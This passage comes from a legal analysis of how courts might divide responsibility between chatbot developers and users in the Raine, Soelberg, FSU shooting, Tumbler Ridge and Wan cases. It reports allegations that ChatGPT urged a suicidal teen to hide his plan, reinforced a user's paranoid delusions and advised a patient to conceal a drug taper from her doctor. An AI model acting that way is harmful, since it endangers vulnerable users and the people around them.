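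The complaint attributes these replies to decisions at OpenAI. In 2022 ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this refusal with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The instruction also told the model not to encourage self-harm, which the family's lawyers consider incompatible with the rest. On February 12, 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. According to the complaint, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold.

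In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows the chatbot did not cause his death, Bloomberg Law reports. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he first used it. Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists defences including lack of causation, comparative fault, misuse and Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide.

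OpenAI's misuse defence relies on its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI argued that if anything "caused" the death, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in 1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the press that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

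OpenAI says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* notes that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's description against them.

### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused a user's suicide, or on what percentage of the fault the user should bear.

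*Garcia v. Character Technologies* might have produced such a ruling. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on May 21, 2025. The judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so on causation the order implies at most that Garcia could win if she proved her account.

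The parties settled in 2026, before a jury heard the evidence. The settlement doesn't show who would have won on causation, because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid a trial or a strong one to avoid losing. It also left open how Florida's 50 percent threshold would apply to a 14-year-old.

Many of the private suits against OpenAI are now in one California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), which brings similar cases from different counties before one judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

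San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, began the proceeding with 12 cases, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in one of the Soelberg cases, which concern a killing by a ChatGPT user. The order paused every case, including further disputes over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, until a trial judge took over. The pause partly explains why a case filed in August 2025 had no ruling on the suicide rule more than a year later.

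The families' original request for coordination covered eight of those cases. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The families predicted that OpenAI would raise the same defences in all eight. One judge can settle a shared legal question, such as whether suicide ends a developer's liability, for the whole group. Factual causation depends more on the individual case, because evidence that a safer reply would have saved a 16-year-old with suicidal thoughts does little to show that one would have saved a 48-year-old man.

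By July the proceeding had about two dozen suits. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number could reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The litigation could last for years. On December 1, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

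A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take the cases outside strict product liability. The families answer that they are suing over design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will have to prove negligence and will face the restrictive rule on suicide that *Tate* set out for such claims.

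One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, who died in April 2026. According to the San Francisco Focal's account of the allegations, he had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and questions about faith. After he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot allegedly became a kind of philosophy mentor and introduced existential ideas that he had not asked about. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the conversations led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. In late March, Mathias allegedly began to express suicidal thoughts and asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that it romanticised death. His last reported conversation was on April 22, nearly four weeks after he allegedly began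 to express suicidal thoughts.

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, the day the Habib family filed. The eight new suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state might prove that OpenAI misled parents without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so these cases could end in large penalties without settling how responsibility should be divided.

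Federal courts haven't resolved it either. In another Soelberg case, the court decided only that the federal suit doesn't have to wait for the state one (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

### Would Adam Raine have died anyway?

The but-for test works poorly on a single reply in a case like this. If Adam was having 300 chats a day, OpenAI could argue that removing almost any one message would have changed nothing, because so many similar ones remained. Each message would have a low degree of responsibility, like one vote in an 11–0 election, while all the messages together might have a degree of 1. A design-defect claim avoids this difficulty by treating the design behind all the messages as the cause.

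The family must then show that a different design would probably have saved Adam. One possibility is the rule of outright refusal that OpenAI allegedly abandoned in May 2024. But Adam began using ChatGPT regularly four months after that, so he had no regular use under the old rule to compare with what came later. An expert would have to rely on evidence of how other suicidal teenagers respond to refusals.

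According to the complaint, Adam's use of ChatGPT rose sharply after the rule change of February 2025. This doesn't show that the change caused the rise. If his condition was getting worse for other reasons, he would probably have written more often, and more about self-harm, whatever the rules were. A tenfold increase in such messages also doesn't mean a tenfold increase in the risk of death. ChatGPT had allegedly begun discussing methods in January, so the February change can't explain how those discussions started.

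The family would probably do best to compare the chatbot with one that keeps talking but gives no help with the plan and presses the user to tell someone. If Adam did write that he wanted someone to find the evidence and stop him, a reply that encouraged him to show his mother might have led to help that day. In that case, no one would have to guess how he would have reacted to a refusal, because he had already said what he wanted to happen. The family would still need evidence about what would have happened next, including how his relatives would have responded and whether treatment would have worked.

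OpenAI's 100 referrals are relevant to the same question but hard to interpret by themselves. If Adam received that many messages telling him to seek help, we might doubt that another would have saved him. But at 300 chats a day, ten days in April would account for 3,000 chats, so the referrals could be a small fraction of what he read. We also can't learn much about the effect of a consistent referral from one that the chatbot later contradicts. If ChatGPT told Adam to confide in people he trusted and then urged him to hide his plan from his family, the second message may have undone the effect of the first. The sealed transcripts should show how often that happened.

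### The suicide rule and its exceptions

Even if a safer design would have saved Adam, OpenAI can argue that his suicide was a superseding cause. Under *Tate*, a suicide ends liability for negligence unless the negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide.

The Raines' best evidence on factual causation is that their son hoped someone would stop him, which suggests that a better reply might have saved him. But this evidence could also hurt their case, because it suggests that he was still undecided, and OpenAI could argue that he therefore had the power to refrain. The family would need a psychiatrist to explain how someone can want rescue and still be unable to stop without it. Their task would be easier in England, under *Corr*.

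Evidence that Adam was already at risk helps OpenAI, but it also makes his death more foreseeable, because OpenAI knows about his years of suicidal thoughts from what he told ChatGPT. This lets the family cite *Green*, the case about the drug rehabilitation centre.

OpenAI will say that, unlike the centre, it never undertook to treat anyone. The family can respond by pointing to the alleged instruction never to quit the conversation. If OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should stay with suicidal users and give them a place to feel understood, it chose a role in their care, even if it didn't call that role treatment. OpenAI could reply that listening to someone doesn't give a company the duties of a hospital, and that the pastors in *Nally* had also listened.

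The exception in *Tate* for defendants who intend to cause serious distress fits this complaint poorly. The family alleges that executives knew GPT-4o's emotional features would endanger minors and launched it anyway, which sounds like recklessness. But their seven claims cover strict liability, negligence, unfair business practices, wrongful death and what Adam could have sued for if he had lived. None is for intentional infliction of emotional distress, so the family might have to amend the complaint to use this exception.

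Some of the other families have tried a different approach. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, four of the original eight cases include negligence per se, the theory that breaking a law meant to protect people is itself evidence of carelessness. The request for coordination cites California's criminal provisions on aiding suicide and involuntary manslaughter. Tech Justice Law (2026) lists "deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide" among the claims in its October suits, which include Habib's.

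This theory could avoid the suicide rule, since it would be strange to hold that a company broke a law against encouraging suicide and then excuse it because a suicide followed. Proving that the encouragement was "deliberate" would be difficult, because a family would need evidence that people at the company knew the model was encouraging suicidal users and chose to let it continue.

### Can a 16-year-old be at fault?

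A teenager can be partly at fault in law. Under California's model jury instruction for minors, jurors compare the minor's conduct with what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience would have done, rather than with what an adult would have done. At 16, Adam was old enough for a jury to assign him some fault, though it could assign him less because of his mental state.

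Before setting his percentage of fault, the jury would have to decide what he did wrong and whether it contributed to his death. The weakest example OpenAI gives is his lack of parental consent. If his parents would have let him use ChatGPT for homework, asking them would have changed nothing, so his failure to ask wasn't a but-for cause of his death. California law also lets minors disown most contracts, which makes it harder to hold a 16-year-old to a company's terms.

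OpenAI wants credit for more than 100 referrals, but ChatGPT made at least some of them in the kind of conversation that OpenAI now describes as misuse under its ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm. If the complaint is right about the May 2024 instruction, OpenAI had told the model to stay in such conversations. The ban is also good evidence that OpenAI foresaw this kind of use, which undermines the claim that Adam's use was "unforeseeable".

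A stronger argument that Adam was at fault, in line with Appelbaum's proposal, would be that he deliberately got round a working safeguard. The jury would need to know whether he understood what the safeguard was for, how ill he was at the time, and whether ChatGPT had shown him how to avoid it.

The deduction also depends on what duty OpenAI had. If a court followed *Cowan* and held that OpenAI's duty included protecting users from self-harm, it would make no deduction. In *Reeves*, the court deducted 50 percent even though the police had such a duty, but the prisoner was an adult and apparently of sound mind.

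### What a Shapley calculation would need

Calculating Shapley values requires specifying what each party contributed, and in a suicide case that choice can determine each party's share. Suppose we treat the suicide itself as the user's contribution. Nobody dies without it, so v(model) = 0. If it occurs, the user dies whatever the chatbot wrote, so v(user) and v(user and model) are both 1. Adding the model never increases the value, so its share is zero.

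This is the old suicide rule in numerical form. It treats the decision to die as fixed, although the family argues that the conversations changed it. For the conversations to count as a contribution, the calculation has to treat the death as the outcome and some earlier act, such as getting round a safeguard, as the user's contribution.

We would then need the same four risks as in the running example. For a user like Adam, these are the risk of suicide with a safer design and no attempt to get round it, with each failure alone, and with both. We can't estimate any of them from his case, which shows only that one teenager died after one series of conversations. OpenAI's records could show how many other users had similar conversations, but not whether someone who stopped writing had died, recovered or closed the account.

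The calculation would also need a list of players. The complaint has 24 defendants, including 20 unnamed employees and investors. Counting each as a separate player would cut Adam's share of a joint harm from 50 percent to 4 percent, so they would have to be grouped as one developer. OpenAI might want to add other players, since Edelson complains that its answer to the lawsuit tries to find fault in everyone else.

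Finally, to account for the influence of ChatGPT's replies on Adam's own conduct, we would need to know how likely he would have been to get around a safer chatbot's safeguards, and nobody knows that either.

### How far the award could move

The legal methods don't need those four risks, but their results depend heavily on which account the court accepts. Take damages of $1,000,000, with percentages of fault chosen only for illustration. Under California law, possible results include:

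| Findings | Award |
| --- | --- |
| A safer design would have saved Adam, and OpenAI had a duty to protect him from self-harm that rules out any deduction | $1,000,000 |
| A safer design would have saved him, and he was 10 percent at fault | $900,000 |
| A safer design would have saved him, but he knowingly defeated a working safeguard and was 40 percent at fault | $600,000 |
| A safer design would have saved him, but ChatGPT is a service and his suicide was a voluntary act | $0 |
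| He would probably have died anyway | $0 |

The first two results would mean largely accepting the complaint, and the last two would mean accepting one of OpenAI's main arguments. The third combines these positions, since a jury could believe both that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from telling his family and that he had ignored many offers of help.

All of these results except the last assume that a safer design would have saved him, yet they range from nothing to the full amount. The percentage of fault may therefore matter less than the judge's rulings on the suicide rule and on whether ChatGPT is a product. Those rulings could also affect settlements in the other coordinated cases, since a family that might recover nothing has a strong reason to accept a modest offer.

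The family has the burden of proving that a safer chatbot would probably have saved Adam. If the jury thinks it equally likely that he would have lived or died with one, the family loses on causation, even if OpenAI hasn't proved its own account.

### Do earlier warning signs reduce the company's share?

Voinea and colleagues argue in the philosophy paper *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that companies are responsible for harm from their chatbots because they keep some control over the chatbots after release. A novelist has no comparable control over copies that readers already own. In the Raine case, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handled suicide while Adam was using it, if the dates in the complaint are correct. Carrier Management reports that after his parents sued, the company announced parental controls and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress.

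Those later changes may also be useful as evidence. California generally doesn't let a claimant use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction doesn't apply to strict product liability claims. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect what the jury hears about the new controls.

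Miers instead emphasises the warning signs that users showed before they used a chatbot. Those signs may indicate causes that no change to a chatbot would have removed, and OpenAI makes the same argument about Adam.

A company can have the power to protect a user who was already in danger, so both could be right about the same case. They disagree about what matters most, and that disagreement affects the company's share of responsibility only if we know how the user's earlier risk and the conversations combined.

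Suppose a user's risk of suicide after the harmful conversations is 0.60, the same figure as for the careless user in the running example. If the risk with a safer chatbot would have been 0.10, the probability of necessity is 83 percent. If earlier illness had already raised that risk to 0.30, the probability of necessity is exactly 50 percent, which isn't enough for the civil standard. If illness had raised it to 0.50, the probability of necessity is 17 percent. On these figures, Miers's point could defeat a family's whole claim.

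But the conversations might instead multiply the user's existing risk. If they raise a healthy user's risk from 0.01 to 0.06 and a vulnerable user's from 0.10 to 0.60, the probability of necessity is 83 percent for both. Users with warning signs would then be the ones the chatbot endangers most, and those signs would not make it any less likely that the chatbot caused their deaths. Warning signs precede many suicides that involve no chatbot, so we would expect to find them in these cases whether or not the conversations had an effect. To determine which pattern holds, an expert would have to compare vulnerable users who had harmful conversations with similar users who didn't.

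The Habib case may be a better test of Miers's argument than *Raine*. Tech Justice Law describes Mathias as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and reports that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, his risk with a safer chatbot was probably low, and a large increase would be easier to attribute to the conversations. But this description comes from his lawyers, and a teenager can hide distress from his family. Ruling out the causes that investigators looked for also doesn't prove that the chatbot was responsible.

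Voinea and colleagues' argument also has a gap, because a company's ability to change its product doesn't show that it could have identified a particular user in time. On this point, the Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems tracked Adam's decline and never intervened. Habib's family could point to the nearly four weeks between his first reported suicidal messages and his last reported conversation. If either allegation is true, the company could have acted and had information that should have prompted it to.

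A history of warning signs helps the developer on causation no matter who knew about it. If only the family or a doctor knew, the history gave the developer no reason to act differently, but if the user described it to the chatbot, the developer's failure to respond is more blameworthy. OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is an example of the second case, because it comes from his own messages to ChatGPT.

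## Harm to other people and harm from bad advice

On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Connecticut house they shared, and then killed himself. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court over her death. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court over his death. Both suits blame the same conversations with ChatGPT, but Adams was a blameless victim, while Soelberg's own conduct may count against his estate.

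### One set of conversations, two deaths

Soelberg spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o over several months. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Lyons also blames the chatbot's tendency to agree with users and a memory feature that carried earlier conversations into later ones.

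In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons suit because the state suit covered the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13. In passages quoted by Courthouse News, he doubted that one case would settle the other because a design might encourage delusions in a way that caused Adams's death but not Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. He also reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about. The order did not address who was responsible, and neither suit appears to have produced a ruling on that question since.

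The second reason could, oddly, make the failure-to-warn claim stronger for the killer than for his victim. The Raines cite evidence that OpenAI was already writing rules about suicidal users in May 2024, but the company may have had less reason to expect that deluded users would attack their relatives.

On factual causation, Lyons alleges that the deaths would not have happened "but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. But her complaint describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* notes that he had been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. OpenAI can argue in both suits that he would have formed the same beliefs even if ChatGPT had questioned them. An expert would want to know what he believed about his mother before he started talking to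 ChatGPT.

Soelberg may have killed himself because he had just killed his mother. If so, the replies could be a but-for cause of his suicide only by leading him to kill her, and some courts won't compensate a person for the consequences of their own crime. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman with schizophrenia had killed her mother during a psychotic episode after a health trust negligently failed to return her to hospital. The UK Supreme Court rejected her claim against the trust. An American court need not follow that decision. OpenAI could still make a similar argument against a claim by Soelberg's estate, but not against one by his mother's.

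The two estates also face different arguments over proximate cause. In the mother's case, OpenAI will argue that the son's deliberate killing ended its liability. That defence is weak under the Restatement's risk standard, because one danger of a chatbot confirming a user's belief that his mother is trying to kill him is that he may act on it. In the son's case, the suicide rule applies. A claim that ChatGPT reinforced a psychosis fits the exception in *Tate* for uncontrollable impulses better than the Raine claim does, but the estate would still have to show that he could not resist the impulse to kill himself.

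Adams was not at fault, so a court can reduce her estate's award only by assigning part of the loss to her son. His illness would not remove his share and might not reduce it, since section 41 of California's Civil Code makes a person of unsound mind liable for the wrongs they do. In his own estate's suit, a court that followed *Cowan* would hold him only to the care he was capable of, so his illness could largely excuse his part in his own death.

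A Shapley calculation needs invented numbers. Suppose that among a million users with paranoid beliefs, 10 would kill someone if the chatbot questioned those beliefs and 60 would if it agreed with them. Users without such beliefs would kill nobody in either case. The probability of necessity for the agreeing replies is 50/60, or 83 percent. The beliefs alone account for 10 killings, and the other 50 require both the beliefs and the replies. Splitting those 50 equally attributes 35 of the 60 killings to the user and 25, or 42 percent, to the model.

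If a jury thinks a deliberate killing is four times as blameworthy as a careless design, the weighted version splits the 50 into 40 and 10, and the model's share falls to 17 percent. A developer could easily be a but-for cause of a death and still have a small share of the responsibility.

Suppose the equal-weight figures also held for suicide and the damages in each suit were $1,000,000. Soelberg's estate would recover $417,000 and bear the rest. His mother's estate might recover either $417,000 or the full $1,000,000 from OpenAI, depending on who has to bear her son's share.

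### Who pays the attacker's share

When the attacker can't pay, the rule for his share can matter more than the percentages. Take the earlier split of 80 percent for the attacker and 20 percent for the developer, and suppose that $400,000 of the $1,000,000 in damages is economic and $600,000 is non-economic:

| Rule | The developer pays |
| --- | --- |
| Several liability for everything | $200,000 |
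| California | $520,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | $1,000,000 |

In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury put 75 percent of the fault on a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar, 20 percent on the bar for poor security and 5 percent on the customer. The California Court of Appeal held that the bar owed only 20 percent of the non-economic damages. Under California law, the bar still owed all of the economic damages.

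Florida normally uses several liability, under which each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, but its comparative fault statute excludes actions "based upon an intentional tort". In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the state's supreme court applied that exclusion to a customer's negligence suit over a shooting in a store's car park, reasoning that a business shouldn't pay less because of the crime its security was supposed to prevent. In 2023 the legislature required juries to count the criminal's fault in suits against property owners. A chatbot developer isn't a property owner, so a victim in Florida can argue that the older rule still applies and that the developer owes the full damages.

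The EU reaches the same result more simply. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce a producer's liability. The directive's preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security flaw in a product, so the rule covers deliberate wrongdoing, however serious, as well as carelessness. The victim still has to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

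The EU rule is easier to defend when the missing safeguard was meant to stop that kind of attack. If the developer can shift 80 percent of the loss onto someone who can't pay, it has much less reason to build the safeguard. But the rule is harsh if the defect was minor and the attacker caused nearly all the harm. European courts can't assign the developer only a small share of the liability, so they may become less willing to find a defect at all.

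### The Florida State University shooting

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court in May 2026. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) reports that she alleges ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and that she also sued the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner. Elizabeth Mall, who is suing in the same court, names only OpenAI companies and Sam Altman as defendants in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*.

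OpenAI might be able to reduce its share of liability even if the plaintiffs don't sue the gunman. If Florida's several-only rule applies, OpenAI can ask the jury to assign fault to him as a nonparty. But if the exclusion for intentional torts applies, his fault may not reduce OpenAI's liability in either suit.

In September 2026 OpenAI moved to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI also appears to rely on free speech, since Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes Joshi's reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

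The argument about knowledge is stronger against a claim that OpenAI should have called the police than against a claim about the model's replies. If nobody at the company had seen the conversations, it didn't know of anyone to report. But a model can be defective even if no employee reads what it writes to a particular user. Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* quotes Joshi as saying that "OpenAI knew this would happen." That may help her prove that the company should have designed the model with dangerous users in mind, but it doesn't show that the company knew about this particular user.

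KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting* reports that OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says ChatGPT provided publicly available information. By the web-search baseline from earlier, if the gunman would have found the same material in a few minutes, the replies added little to the risk, and the model's Shapley share would be close to zero. A design-defect claim compares the model with a safer one, but the widow would still have to show that a refusal would have changed what he did. Her answer to OpenAI is stronger if the alleged harm lies in what the chatbot did with the information, because a search engine doesn't discuss an attack with the person planning it, or have months of messages from which it could recognise the plan.

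The but-for test can also be too easy to pass. Even a small change in an attack can change who dies, so the replies might be a but-for cause of Chabba's death even if the gunman would have killed others without them. If the replies only changed who died, and did so by chance, the death would not result from the risk that made them careless. The widow's case is much stronger if the replies made the attack more likely or more deadly. The most important fact is therefore probably what the gunman intended before he discussed it with ChatGPT.

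### Tumbler Ridge: replies, and a call nobody made

OpenAI knew something about the user before the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and she opened another. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

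Victims, witnesses and families have sued in California. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that 30 more suits followed after mediation failed, and that Premier David Eby said the province intended to join the litigation. The province has since become a plaintiff.

The two alleged wrongs, ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI's failure to report, need separate counterfactuals. The first is what Van Rootselaar would have done if ChatGPT had responded safely throughout. The second is what the police would have done, given the same replies, if OpenAI had called them in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting. They might have removed weapons or arranged treatment. They might also have found nothing they could act on, or already known as much as OpenAI could have told them.

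OpenAI's defence on the merits became public on December 7, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused the user over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. The plaintiffs say updates in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing.

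If she had largely stopped using ChatGPT months before the shooting, its later replies are less likely to have mattered, though earlier ones might have. If she moved to a rival chatbot, its developer may also bear some responsibility. Her drop in use does little to answer the claim about the police, because OpenAI decided in June, before her use fell, not to call them. The 1,800 refusals show both that a safeguard often worked and that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected something wrong.

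On the question of duty, OpenAI told the court that it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". This argument draws on *Tarasoff* and seems strong if the messages that led to the ban described violence without naming anyone. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had a duty because it had reviewed the account, considered it dangerous enough to ban, and discussed whether to tell the police. But a rule that imposes a duty only on companies that review accounts might discourage them from doing so.

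If the court finds no duty to report, OpenAI bears no responsibility for failing to call the police, however likely a call was to save lives. The claim about ChatGPT's replies could still proceed, because it concerns a risk that OpenAI's own product allegedly created. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has called ChatGPT's responses to a user who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" a central issue. The victims and families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. That claim would be harder to prove than negligence, because they would probably need evidence that the company knew it was assisting a crime.

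OpenAI also wants the cases tried in British Columbia. It argues that they involve local police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also says in a filing that much of the evidence about causation is there, where a California court cannot compel it (summarised in MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*).

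OpenAI might use the same list to try to reduce its share. If a police force, a clinic and a school also counted as necessary contributors, OpenAI's equal-weight Shapley share of a joint harm would fall from a half to a fifth. But an institution belongs in the calculation only if it failed to take due care and better conduct would have made the shooting less likely.

Moving the cases might not save OpenAI much money if it loses. Under British Columbia's Negligence Act, careless parties are jointly and severally liable to a victim who was not at fault, so a family could collect all its damages from OpenAI, which could then pursue the other parties for their shares. If the province's own services were careless, a court could reduce what the province recovers for its losses, but not what the families recover.

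### Bowen Wan and the careful patient

In the pending suits over bad advice, there was no attacker and the user did not want to be hurt. So if Bowen Wan's parents prove causation, the main issue in her case is whether she took enough care herself.

EconoTimes' account of the complaint adds details relevant to causation. Wan died on or about February 12, 2026, two or three days after the alleged 25-day schedule would have ended. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her lamotrigine level was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's reference range.

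The low level supports the allegation that she followed the schedule, but people with epilepsy also die of SUDEP while taking their medicine. Neurologists estimate that it kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year. Over four weeks that is less than one in 10,000, so even a large relative increase would leave death unlikely. As with any rare injury, the parents' case depends on whether the taper more than doubled the risk, not on how likely death was. An expert would have to estimate that increase for someone with Wan's history of seizures.

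It is less obvious what would have happened with proper care. Wan worried that lamotrigine affected her speech, and a doctor who knew this might have changed the dose or switched her to another drug with its own risks. Her parents need to show that proper care would probably have kept her alive. This could depend on the doctor's evidence about what would have happened at the appointment on January 29, when Wan was about halfway through the schedule. She died two weeks after that date.

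OpenAI could point to at least three kinds of carelessness.

The first is ignoring a warning. From a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, a user learns that she should check its answers, but not that this schedule might kill her. A specific warning from a pharmacist would matter much more. The drug's label is weak evidence against Wan because it warns against stopping abruptly, and a patient who checked a 25-day schedule against it might have been reassured.

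Withholding facts from a doctor is more serious. Wan did see a doctor, but allegedly didn't mention that she was stopping her medicine. Most people know that doctors can't treat a problem they haven't heard about, so a jury might well put substantial fault on a patient who made that choice on her own. But if ChatGPT advised Wan to keep quiet, blaming only her for the concealment would let the developer benefit from its product's bad advice.

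Her refusal of a blood test helps OpenAI more, because the test might have revealed the taper. ChatGPT's alleged praise came after she refused, so it can't have caused the refusal. The parents would have to connect her refusal to something ChatGPT wrote earlier, such as the advice to hide the taper.

How reasonable it was to trust the advice also depends on how it sounded. A patient who follows her doctor's schedule is not careless just because the schedule is wrong. According to Law360, Wan's parents say ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine. Their daughter's reliance looks more reasonable if the transcript reads like a doctor managing a patient, and less reasonable if ChatGPT repeatedly told her to ask a neurologist and she carried on anyway.

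Proximate cause should be fairly easy to establish, since seizures are the danger the label warns about. Under California's pure comparative fault rule, if a jury found Wan 30 percent at fault because of the concealment and the test, her parents would receive $700,000 of each $1,000,000 in damages. If the jury attributed the concealment to ChatGPT and found Wan 10 percent at fault for the test alone, they would receive $900,000.

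The Shapley value changes in the same direction. In the running example, the user's share fell from 41 percent to 18 percent after an adjustment for carelessness that the reply had caused. Nobody knows the risks needed to calculate Wan's actual share. But the adjustment, like the jury's percentage, would depend on whether she would have told her doctor if ChatGPT had not advised against it. Her conduct at earlier appointments may be the best evidence of that.

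### The pastor who waited

The Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. He sued in California, according to Law360. California law would let him recover some damages even if he was mostly to blame. Florida's 50 percent threshold would matter only if the court applied Florida law because he was injured there.

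His alleged carelessness is that he didn't see a doctor soon enough. How careless that was depends on his symptoms. Someone with mild leg pain can reasonably wait a few days on a chatbot's reassurance, but sudden trouble breathing is a warning in itself. A jury might therefore find that trusting the answer was reasonable early in the delay but not later. The spiritual guidance that allegedly accompanied the medical advice may have increased a pastor's trust. OpenAI could answer that a religious message doesn't make a medical claim more reliable.

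Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot may favour the pastor more than most users. This comparison usually helps the developer, because the user might have found equally bad advice elsewhere. But if the pastor would otherwise have called a doctor, the chatbot replaced a better source of advice. Unlike Wan, Adam Raine or either Soelberg victim, he can also testify about what he would have done, though a jury may discount that testimony because his claim depends on it.

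He also has to prove that earlier treatment would have helped. Suppose prompt care would have prevented the embolism in 40 percent of similar patients. California courts don't compensate for the loss of a chance below 50 percent, so he would recover nothing, even if the advice was terrible and his trust in it reasonable. A Shapley calculation based on risk would still charge the developer for part of the lost 40 percent chance. The courts' approach keeps developers from paying for injuries they probably didn't cause, but across many such cases, they also pay nothing for the injuries they did cause.

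### The methods across the cases

The table shows how each method would divide responsibility if the court accepted the main factual allegations. It also lists the fact most likely to change the result. A missing number in the Shapley column means the necessary risks are unknown.

| Case | Counterfactual tests | Proximate cause | Comparative fault | Shapley value | Deciding fact |
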